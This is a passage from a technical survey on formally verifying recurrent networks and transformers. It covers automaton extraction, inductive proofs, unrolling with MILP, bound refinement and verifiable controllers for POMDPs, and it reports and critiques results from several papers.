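3. If a test contradicts the hypothesis, the mapper replaces the repetitions it does not yet track with fresh numbers and runs the test again. If the outcome is the same, the hypothesis is wrong and the learner receives the counterexample.
4. If the outcome changes, the abstraction is too coarse. The mapper replaces values one at a time until it finds two whose equality matters, adds this comparison, and restarts the learner.

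Learning the login procedure took two such refinements, 283 learning queries and 40 test queries, and ended with seven abstract inputs. Tracking every possible comparison from the start would have required more than 160 inputs, but the learning library slowed down severely above 20. Learning SIP, a protocol that sets up internet calls, took two refinements and 1,153 learning queries and produced a model with 14 states.

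Aarts and colleagues prove that if the hypothesis covers all behaviour of the abstracted system, translating it back gives an over-approximation of the real system. CEGAR relies on this property, which L* lacks. But their tool tests the condition with random inputs, so for an unknown system the over-approximation remains a conjecture.

The method also assumes that the system only compares values for equality, which makes all fresh values interchangeable. But replacing one word of a sentence with another can change a network's answer even if neither word occurs elsewhere in the sentence. One can instead pick a representative for each group and replace every letter of a counterexample with its group's representative. If the network's answer changes, some group contains letters that the network treats differently, and that group needs splitting. An alphabet of 10,000 words allows at most 9,999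 splits, but there is no such limit when the letters are real numbers.

In *Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning*, Xu et al. (2021) learned DFAs from a convolutional network that recognises the handwritten digit 1 in images of 28 × 28 pixels. Each pixel counts as 0 or 1, and each row becomes one letter, the sum of its pixels, so every image is a word of 28 letters over an alphabet of 29. This grouping of rows by their sum stayed fixed, because counterexamples corrected only the automata.

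Learning took about eight hours on average and produced automata averaging 579 states. Only 55% of the images they accepted showed a 1, and they missed 29% of the 1s. Their accuracy of 90% means little, since an automaton that rejected every image would reach about 89%. Xu et al. had chosen this alphabet partly because no two training images with different classifications became the same word. That was weak evidence for the alphabet, because the 59,840 images produced 59,745 different words, so hardly any images shared a word. In a more revealing test, they rearranged the pixels within every row. This leaves the word unchanged, but it changed the network's answer for 5,136 images, in a set where only about 6,700 showed a 1.

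### Intervals as letters

Slimi and colleagues use lattice automata, whose transitions carry intervals instead of separate letters, or boxes if each input is a vector. A transition might apply to all numbers from 1.4 to 3.39. The user first divides the input space into finitely many classes. The learner then builds a tree from recorded runs of the network, widening intervals as new values arrive, and merges states that agree on acceptance and whose hidden states point in similar directions. If two recorded runs pass through the same classes but get different answers, the division is too coarse, and the user has to try a finer one.

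Slimi and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on the seven Tomita languages and on seven numerical versions, whose inputs are numbers between −10 and 10. All 14 automata matched their networks on the test data, and none had more than four states. These figures come from a corrected version. In the workshop version, they had reported agreement of only 63% to 99% on the numerical languages, which they later traced to errors in their code and in the training of the networks. The numerical languages are also an easy test because they depend only on whether each number is negative, so dividing the input space at zero turns them back into the original two-letter languages.

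Slimi and colleagues describe the resulting automaton as an over-approximation, but only of the recorded runs, meaning that it accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepted. They acknowledge that it may reject other sequences that the network accepts. A property proved of the automaton therefore might not hold for the network.

Checking the automaton is as easy as checking a DFA, since it is simple to compute where two boxes overlap. Testing a violation on the network is harder, because the search returns a sequence of boxes, which stands for infinitely many sequences of numbers. If the network accepts one that the specification forbids, the violation is real, but if it rejects the sequence tried, another from the same boxes may still be a violation.

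### Comparing values with earlier ones

Fixed intervals cannot express "each price is higher than the last". A register automaton can, because it stores input values in a few registers and compares new values with them. Two states and one register are enough for strictly increasing sequences. *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) learns such automata from networks and checks their robustness. The results below are from the paper's October 2026 revision.

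The robustness check finds the smallest change to a given sequence that alters the automaton's output. There are infinitely many possible changes, but Hong and colleagues prove that only finitely many values need checking: those in the sequence, the constants in the automata, and a bound on either side. For example, suppose the sequence is 1, 4, 6, the rule is "strictly increasing", and only the last number may change. The smallest change that breaks the rule is from 6 to 4, a value already in the sequence, for a difference of 2. The general problem becomes a shortest-path search, which takes polynomial time for a fixed number of registers. Checking an ordinary property is also decidable, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of registers.

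The learner uses simulated annealing instead of L* to find an automaton that fits labelled sequences. Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. Each candidate may then disagree with the network on at most 30 of 600 new random sequences. For a sequence on which the two agree, the robustness check looks for a nearby sequence that changes the automaton's answer. If it also changes the network's answer, the network is not robust there. Otherwise, the nearby sequence is a false alarm and goes back to the learner as a new example, as in CEGAR.

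Hong and colleagues ran this loop on 19 tasks, each with an LSTM and a transformer and with five measures of distance, for a total of 190 runs:

| Distance | Accepted as robust | Not robust | Undecided after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the last value | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Sum of all changes (Manhattan) | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| Number of substitutions (Hamming) | 2 | 35 | 1 |
| Edit distance | 0 | 36 | 2 |
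| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 38 | 0 |

The completed runs took a median of 186 seconds and discarded 1,837 false alarms. Learning took 92% of the time and limits the method, since the time rose from 6 to 1,029 seconds when the number of registers grew from two to six.

Every "not robust" verdict is certain, because the network itself classified the two sequences differently, but it doesn't always indicate a fault. Dynamic time warping lets a value repeat without adding to the distance, so 1, 4, 4, 6 has distance zero from 1, 4, 6. A network that recognises strictly increasing sequences has to reject the first and accept the second.

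The verdict "robust" is weaker. Hong and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the automaton, and that the network may still change its answer where the automaton does not. At their settings, one round guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the two agree at least 90% of the time. A run may have up to ten rounds, and after ten the guaranteed confidence falls to 50%. By their formula, about 460 more sequences per round would restore it to 95%.

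### Transformers

The black-box form of the loop needs only a network's outputs, so it also works for transformers. Half of the runs by Hong and colleagues used transformers, as did da Silva and Yovine's bracket experiment. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2025) uses the approach to learn Moore machines, which are like DFAs but attach an output to every state.

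Methods that rely on a recurrent hidden state do not carry over directly to transformers, because a transformer has no fixed-size vector that summarises the word so far and determines how it will treat every continuation. The partition search, the regression of Okudono and colleagues and the state merging of Slimi and colleagues therefore do not work on transformers in their present form. If the transformer is bidirectional, a query also cannot resume from a stored hidden state, since every added letter can affect how the transformer processes the earlier ones.

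Da Silva and Yovine tried a second transformer for brackets, a causal one, in which each position depends only on earlier positions. It rejected every non-empty word in their sample, and the learner returned a one-state automaton. This network would pass a check that it accepts only balanced words, so it also needs the reverse check described earlier, that it accepts the words it must.

### Matching the automaton to the task

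A positive result about the network still depends on sampling with each of these models. The models differ in whether they can be checked after they are learned, and in how difficult that check is.

| What the network processes | What to learn | Check of the learned model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested words | Tree automaton or visibly pushdown grammar | Decidable for DFAs and for nested specifications with the same division of the alphabet | Division known in advance; separate test of ill-matched words |
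| Words with numerical outputs | Weighted automaton | Undecidable for thresholds in general; possible up to a length limit or for deterministic probabilistic automata | No general search for violations |
| Words over a large vocabulary | DFA over groups of letters | As for any DFA | Extra queries to split groups; undetected differences within a group |
| Numbers whose range matters | Lattice automaton | Similar to a DFA | Access to hidden states; covers only recorded runs |
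| Numbers whose order matters | Register automaton | Polynomial for a fixed number of registers | Slow learning beyond a few registers |

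## Getting a guarantee instead of a statistical verdict

So far, a favourable verdict about the network has depended on a sample of words, whichever kind of automaton one learns. A guarantee has to cover infinitely many words with finitely many checks. Induction makes this possible because a recurrent network applies the same update function g after every symbol. If a fact about the hidden state holds at the start and each update preserves it, then it holds after words of every length.

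### An inductive proof for all words

Let H be a DFA with start state q₀, transition function δ and accepting states F. For each state q of H, choose a region S_q, which is a set of hidden states. The network and H accept exactly the same words if the regions meet three conditions:

1. *Start.* The initial hidden state h₀ lies in S_q₀.
2. *Step.* For every state q, every symbol a and every hidden state h in S_q, the next hidden state g(h, a) lies in the region of δ(q, a).
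3. *Classification.* The network accepts every hidden state in S_q if q is in F, and rejects every one if it is not.

The proof shows that after any word w, the network's hidden state lies in the region of the state that H reaches on w. For the empty word, this is the start condition. Suppose it holds for w, and let q be the state of H after w. If the next symbol is a, the step condition puts the new hidden state in the region of δ(q, a), which is the state of H after wa. The claim therefore holds for every word, and by the classification condition, both models classify each word the same way.

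A property check needs only half of the third condition, namely that the network rejects every hidden state in the regions of rejecting states. This proves L(R) ⊆ L(H), and the product search establishes L(H) ⊆ L(A) without sampling. The specification automaton A can itself be used as H. If the network meets the specification, suitable regions always exist, because the region for each state p of A can be the set of all hidden states that the network reaches on words leading A to p. It is hard to find regions with a simple enough description, such as boxes. A learned automaton with more states than A may help, because it can replace one complicated region with several simple ones.

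Take a network with a single hidden value, which starts at h₀ = 0 and changes by

g(h, x) = ReLU(0.4h + 0.6x),

where x is 0 for the letter a and 1 for the letter b. The network accepts if h < 0.5. Any two different words that begin with b lead to different hidden values, so the network has infinitely many reachable hidden states. Two regions are still enough. Let H have an accepting state for words that do not end in b, with the region [0, 0.4], and a rejecting state for words that do, with the region [0.6, 1]. One update moves these intervals as follows:

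| Region | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.4] | [0, 0.16] | [0.6, 0.76] |
| [0.6, 1] | [0.24, 0.4] | [0.84, 1] |

Both intervals in the column for a lie inside [0, 0.4], and both in the column for b lie inside [0.6, 1]. The start value 0 is also in [0, 0.4], and the threshold 0.5 separates the two regions. So the network accepts exactly the words, of any length, that do not end in b.

The proof can fail for this correct network if the regions are badly chosen. If the first region is [0, 0.3], the step condition fails because the word bba leads to 0.336. If the second region is all numbers from 0.5 upwards, the condition fails because the letter a takes the hidden value 2 to 0.8, which the network rejects, even though no word leads to 2. A partition of the whole hidden-state space, like the one used to search for counterexamples, typically contains many unreachable values, so its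 regions rarely give a proof without further bounds.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic must also account for rounding errors on the actual computer. In this example, the slightly larger regions [0, 0.42] and [0.58, 1.02] still meet all three conditions if every update is off by up to 0.01.

Each condition concerns at most one step of the network. Once the symbol is fixed, g is a feed-forward function, which takes one input of fixed size and has no memory. Existing verifiers for feed-forward networks can either find an input in one region whose output falls outside another or prove that none exists. An automaton with 26 states over five letters, the average size in the main PDV experiment, has 130 step conditions. However, the largest LSTM in that experiment stores 4,800 numbers. A box in that space has 9,600 faces, so the 130 conditions become about 1.2 million separate queries. LSTMs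 and GRUs also need a verifier that can bound their smooth activation functions.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses the same kind of induction, but with bounds for each time step instead of a region for each automaton state. It also mentions work by Zhang and colleagues that computes polytopes containing the hidden states of networks for cognitive tasks. None of the methods described below takes its regions from a learned automaton.

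### Unrolling the network for a fixed number of steps

Induction is unnecessary if the sequences have a known maximum length. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, copy the network once per time step and feed each copy's hidden values into the next. This produces a feed-forward network that reads the whole sequence at once and gives the same output as the original on every sequence of that length.

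They then translate the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only integer values. For each ReLU unit, a 0-or-1 variable indicates whether the unit outputs zero or passes its input on. A solver either finds a sequence that violates the property or proves that there is none. Both answers are certain, but they cover only the chosen number of steps.

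How the copies receive their inputs greatly affects the size of the first layer. One construction multiplies all inputs by their weights at the start and carries the results forward until they are needed, while a second carries the raw inputs forward. Akintunde and colleagues tested a network with 16 hidden units and two inputs. For eight steps, the first layer has 128 values in the first construction and 30 in the second.

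The network had to keep a pendulum upright by pushing left or right. The pendulum started at or slightly to the right of the vertical, and the property was that after n steps it had not fallen more than a given angle to the left. For n = 8, the solver took 240 to 693 seconds with the first construction and about 0.7 seconds with the second. The slowest check with the second construction took 32 seconds, at n = 7. For one violated property, the solver returned a run in which the controller pushed left three times in a row and let the pendulum fall. These results are exact for a piecewise linear approximation of the pendulum, so a violation still has to be replayed on the real one.

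If the inputs are letters and the sequences are short, running the network on every word gives the same certainty as a solver. A solver is useful when there are too many words to run, or when the inputs are real numbers, as they were here. But each further step in the sequence adds another copy of the network, and the solver's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units.

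### Replacing the copies with an invariant

Jacoby and colleagues keep only one copy of the network. They turn its stored hidden values into ordinary inputs and add the time step t as another input. An *invariant*, a formula that holds at every step, limits what the stored values can be at time t. If every combination of inputs that satisfies the invariant also satisfies the property, then every real run satisfies the property too.

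One of their examples has a single hidden unit that adds each input to its stored value and applies ReLU. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the output must stay below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is that the stored value at step t is at most 3(t − 1). The proof has three parts:

- At t = 1, the stored value is 0, and so is the bound.
- If the stored value is at most 3(t − 1), then after an input of at most 3 it is at most 3t, which is the bound for step t + 1.
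- At t = 5, the stored value is at most 12, so the output is at most 15.

The first part is trivial, and a feed-forward verifier can check the other two. Their tool finds the slope, here 3, automatically. For a single unit, it can use binary search, raising the slope if the second part fails (the bound is too tight) and lowering it if the third part fails (the bound is too loose). When several units influence each other, changing one slope can invalidate the bound on another unit, so the tool uses a MILP solver to find candidate values for all the slopes together.

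Such bounds can be very loose, because they grow with time even if the hidden values do not. In the one-value network above, the first b takes the hidden value from 0 to 0.6, so the smallest valid slope is 0.6. After 20 letters, the bound is 12, although the true value never reaches 1. This bound is enough to prove that the network accepts words ending in a if they have at most three letters, but not if they are longer, while the two fixed intervals are enough for words of any length.

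An invariant of this form also puts all sequences of the same length into one region. Proving "no bb" requires separating the hidden states after words with bb from those after words without it. Regions tied to automaton states can separate them.

Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each. The networks had one or two recurrent layers with two, four or eight units per layer, followed by five layers without memory. Each query covered 2 to 20 time steps and allowed every input value to change by up to 0.01 at each step. The tool proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, or 67%, and left the other 931 unresolved. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. On a smaller network with 180 time steps, the tool took 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours.

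The proved property is weaker than full robustness. Each query showed only that the second-place speaker could not overtake the first-place one, and the other 18 were left out. The unperturbed inputs were also constant over time, unlike real speech. The tool handles simple ReLU networks, and support for LSTMs and GRUs was left to future work.

### Splitting intervals that cross zero

A third approach computes bounds for every neuron at every time step. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, build on POPQORN, an existing method of this kind. POPQORN encloses each activation function between two straight lines and uses these lines to bound the final scores. The network is certainly robust around an input if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class.

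ReLU causes no error if the sign of a neuron's input is certain. If the input can be anywhere between −0.04 and 0.09, the upper line has the value 0.028 at zero, where ReLU outputs 0. Later time steps reuse this overestimate, so errors from early steps can accumulate.

Lin and Hong therefore split such an interval at zero and calculate the rest of the sequence once for each half. ReLU needs no approximation for that neuron in either half, and the input is certified if both calculations succeed. In their worked example, the first calculation gives a lower bound of 0.18 for the correct class and an upper bound of 0.21 for its strongest competitor, so it doesn't certify the input. After one split, the bounds are 0.23 and 0.19 in one half and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, which certifies it.

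Splitting k neurons can create 2^k cases, so the choice of neurons matters. Lin and Hong use SHAP, a method for attributing a network's output to its parts, to estimate how strongly each neuron influences the score of the correct class. They keep the five most influential neurons whose intervals cross zero and split them earliest first, because a tighter bound at an early step improves the bounds at all later steps. They allow at most 31 splits.

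They tested networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on images presented as sequences of 8 to 32 steps and on pen strokes of 30 to 45 steps, with 50 inputs for each setting. For each input, they increased the permitted perturbation in steps of 0.001 until the method without splitting failed, and then tried again with splitting. The table shows how many of these failures splitting turned into proofs for networks with 32 hidden units:

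| Data | Steps | ReLU network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 8 | 33 of 47 | 28 of 50 |
| Images | 32 | 17 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 24 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 11 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

A success in this test may extend the proved radius by only 0.001. Longer sequences are harder because five neurons account for a smaller share of the total error. LSTMs follow a similar pattern. In tests with 4 to 32 hidden units and one to seven steps, splitting succeeded on up to 38 of 49 failed proofs at two steps, but only 8 to 15 of 50 at seven. Splitting always took longer than the basic method.

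### What a failed proof means

L* learns new facts about the network from counterexamples, whereas bound refinement splits intervals only to make the calculation more precise. If the proof still fails, the network may be faulty or the bounds may be too loose, so Lin and Hong's method returns "unknown" rather than "violated".

Any violation PDV finds is real, and a completed proof from sound bounds is also certain because the bounds contain every possible run. It makes sense to run PDV first, since no proof can succeed if the network violates the property. If PDV finds no violation, its final automaton can help in choosing which regions to try for the proof.

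When a step condition fails, the check also returns a concrete hidden state h and a symbol that takes h to the wrong region. This is a violation only if some word leads to h. If the user cannot find such a word, the next step is to shrink or split the region to exclude h and recheck all the affected conditions.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) presents the closest counterpart to classical CEGAR, a method for feed-forward networks. It merges neurons as CEGAR merges states, and the merged network is a true over-approximation. The property to verify is that the network's single output never exceeds a limit c, so the merged network's output must never be smaller than the original's.

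To ensure this, the method first replaces each neuron with up to four copies. The outgoing weights of each copy all have the same sign, and raising its value can only push the final output in one direction. Two neurons of the same type in the same layer can then merge. If higher values raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights from each source; if they lower it, it takes the smaller. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the originals. The loop then works as follows:

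1. Merge neurons, and check the smaller network with an existing verifier.
2. If its output never exceeds c, neither does that of the original, and the property holds.
3. Otherwise, run the original network on the input that the verifier found. If the output exceeds c there too, report a violation.
4. If not, the counterexample is spurious. Split one original neuron off from its group and return to the verifier.

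For example, suppose three neurons receive the first input with weights 1, 4 and 2, and the second with weights −2, −1 and −3. If higher values raise the output, the merged neuron has weights 4 and −1. On the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has 4. The method multiplies the error in each weight by the error in the neuron's value. The largest product is 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 4 for the third, so the method splits off the first.

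If the verifier always finishes, the loop must end by the time it has undone all the merging. L* is not guaranteed to end when the network's language is not regular.

Elboher and colleagues tested the loop on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 hidden neurons. With a limit of 20 hours per query, it solved 58 of 90 queries, compared with 35 for the verifier Marabou alone. On a second set of 900 robustness queries, Marabou alone solved more, 893 compared with 805. But on the 805 queries that both solved, the median time was 0.026 seconds with merging and 15 seconds without. An over-approximation often gives a quick answer, but refining it repeatedly can take longer than checking the original network directly.

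Each step condition in the inductive proof is a feed-forward query, so this loop could also check those conditions for ReLU networks. A later algorithm, in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), works with a smaller network but returns either a counterexample or an explicit proof for the original one. An explicit proof lets people judge the verdict without trusting the verifier.

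### Using the automaton instead of the network

If the learned automaton H satisfies L(H) ⊆ L(A), one can obtain a guarantee without proving anything about the network by deploying H in its place. In the earlier "no bb" example, deploying the second hypothesis would have avoided the network's fault, because that hypothesis was identical to the specification.

The guarantee covers only the property, so the automaton's accuracy needs a separate test. For example, an automaton that rejects every word satisfies any specification of this kind. The 134-state automaton from the email network is inaccurate, so it would be useless as a replacement no matter what one could prove about it.

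For an acceptor, a simpler arrangement that keeps the network's accuracy is to run A beside the network and accept a word only if both accept it. The combined system cannot violate the specification, and it differs from the network only on forbidden words. This doesn't work for robustness, where the specification depends on an original word that the system does not have. It is also not enough for a controller, because an action that is harmless in itself can lead to a position from which a collision is unavoidable.

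Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) study controllers of this kind in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an environment in which actions have random outcomes and the controller sees only part of the current situation. A *finite-state controller* tracks earlier observations with a finite set of memory nodes instead of an RNN's hidden state, and assigns a probability to each action based on the current node and observation.

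To extract such a controller, Carr and colleagues insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into B values, each −1, 0 or 1. This gives at most 3^B memory nodes. They run the modified network in the environment model and record which node follows which. Combining the controller with the POMDP gives a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and chance. A model checker can calculate exactly how likely this chain is to satisfy the requirement.

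In their smallest example, the controller must reach a target with probability at least 0.9, but three of the situations on the way look the same to it. A controller with one memory node that always goes up reaches the target with probability one third. Adding a second node lets it alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement.

If the requirement fails, the model checker identifies the critical combinations of situation and memory node. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the journal version by Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), bases the next step on how random the controller's choices are there. If they are nearly random, the network has not learned what to do and needs more training. The new training data start from the critical situations and show the actions of a policy that can see the whole environment. If the choices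 are clear but wrong, the controller probably has too little memory, so the method increases B and extracts a new controller.

This loop resembles CEGAR, but a counterexample can change the network as well as the model. The method doesn't test whether the network shares the controller's fault, but that test is unnecessary if only the controller will run. As Carr and colleagues note, the method may never find a controller that meets the requirement, but the model checker's result for each controller is exact for the POMDP. That result holds in the real environment only as far as the POMDP describes the environment correctly.

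In the 2020 experiments, the extracted controllers had between 2 and 16 memory nodes. The largest task had 160,000 states, and a controller with nine nodes avoided all obstacles and reached its target with probability 0.98. The computation took 8,173 seconds. An established solver ran out of memory on a version with only 625 states. On problems small enough for exact comparison, the results were often within about 2% of the best known value, although in one maze and one grid the expected cost was 9% to 10% higher than with a planning tool.

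### The scaling objection and a sampled alternative

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that extraction is limited to small networks because it depends on discretisation heuristics that scale exponentially with the number of hidden values. The bound of 3^B nodes does grow exponentially with B, but only combinations that occur in the simulated runs become memory nodes, and 16 were enough for the controllers above.

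Extraction also does not need the hidden state. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) learn controllers from recorded observations and actions alone. One of their two methods arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges nodes that are followed by similar behaviour. The other trains a second network whose memory is discrete from the start, which lets the user control the size of the controller. A model checker then evaluates the controller exactly. They report better results than current POMDP solvers on problems with large state spaces.

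The objection has more force for a user who has to keep the network. Verifying an extracted controller then proves nothing about the system in use, and an exact analysis of the network may be out of reach. Marzari and Marchesini prove that it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, to calculate what share of the hidden-state space leads to an undesired action. They propose estimating this share instead, with a method called RNN-ProVe:

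1. During training, record which hidden states occur in each situation.
2. Train a classifier to recognise hidden states that can occur in a given situation.
3. Draw random hidden states for the situation of interest and discard those that the classifier considers impossible.
4. Run the network on the rest and count the undesired actions.

They tested it on controllers that had to avoid obstacles on a grid, and compared it with a slow, exhaustive calculation that used the same kind of filter. All the estimates in the table used a million random hidden states and have a stated confidence of 99%:

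| Grid | GRU units | Exhaustive calculation | RNN-ProVe | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% ± 1.0% | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05% | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | Unfinished after 45 min | 0.79% ± 2.61% | 4.94% |

Each estimate took less than 0.03 seconds once the classifier was built. The last column shows how much unreachable hidden states can distort the estimate. Without the filter, the estimated rate for the smallest grid was about 17 times too high. Unreachable states also make an inductive proof fail when its regions are too large.

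RNN-ProVe returns another statistical verdict, similar to a PAC guarantee but about hidden states instead of words. It weights all possible hidden states equally, however often the controller reaches them, so the result is not the probability of a collision in use. The stated margin of error may also be too small, because it adds the classifier's error rate to the sampling error even though the reported percentage refers only to the hidden states that pass the filter. On the largest grid, the classifier was wrong in 1.64% of cases, and about 13% of the random hidden states passed. If the classifier is wrong equally often on random hidden states, its mistakes could make up about 13% of those that passed, far more than the stated margin of 2.61%. Even that margin is larger than the estimate of 0.79%, so the result cannot show that the controller is free of violations.
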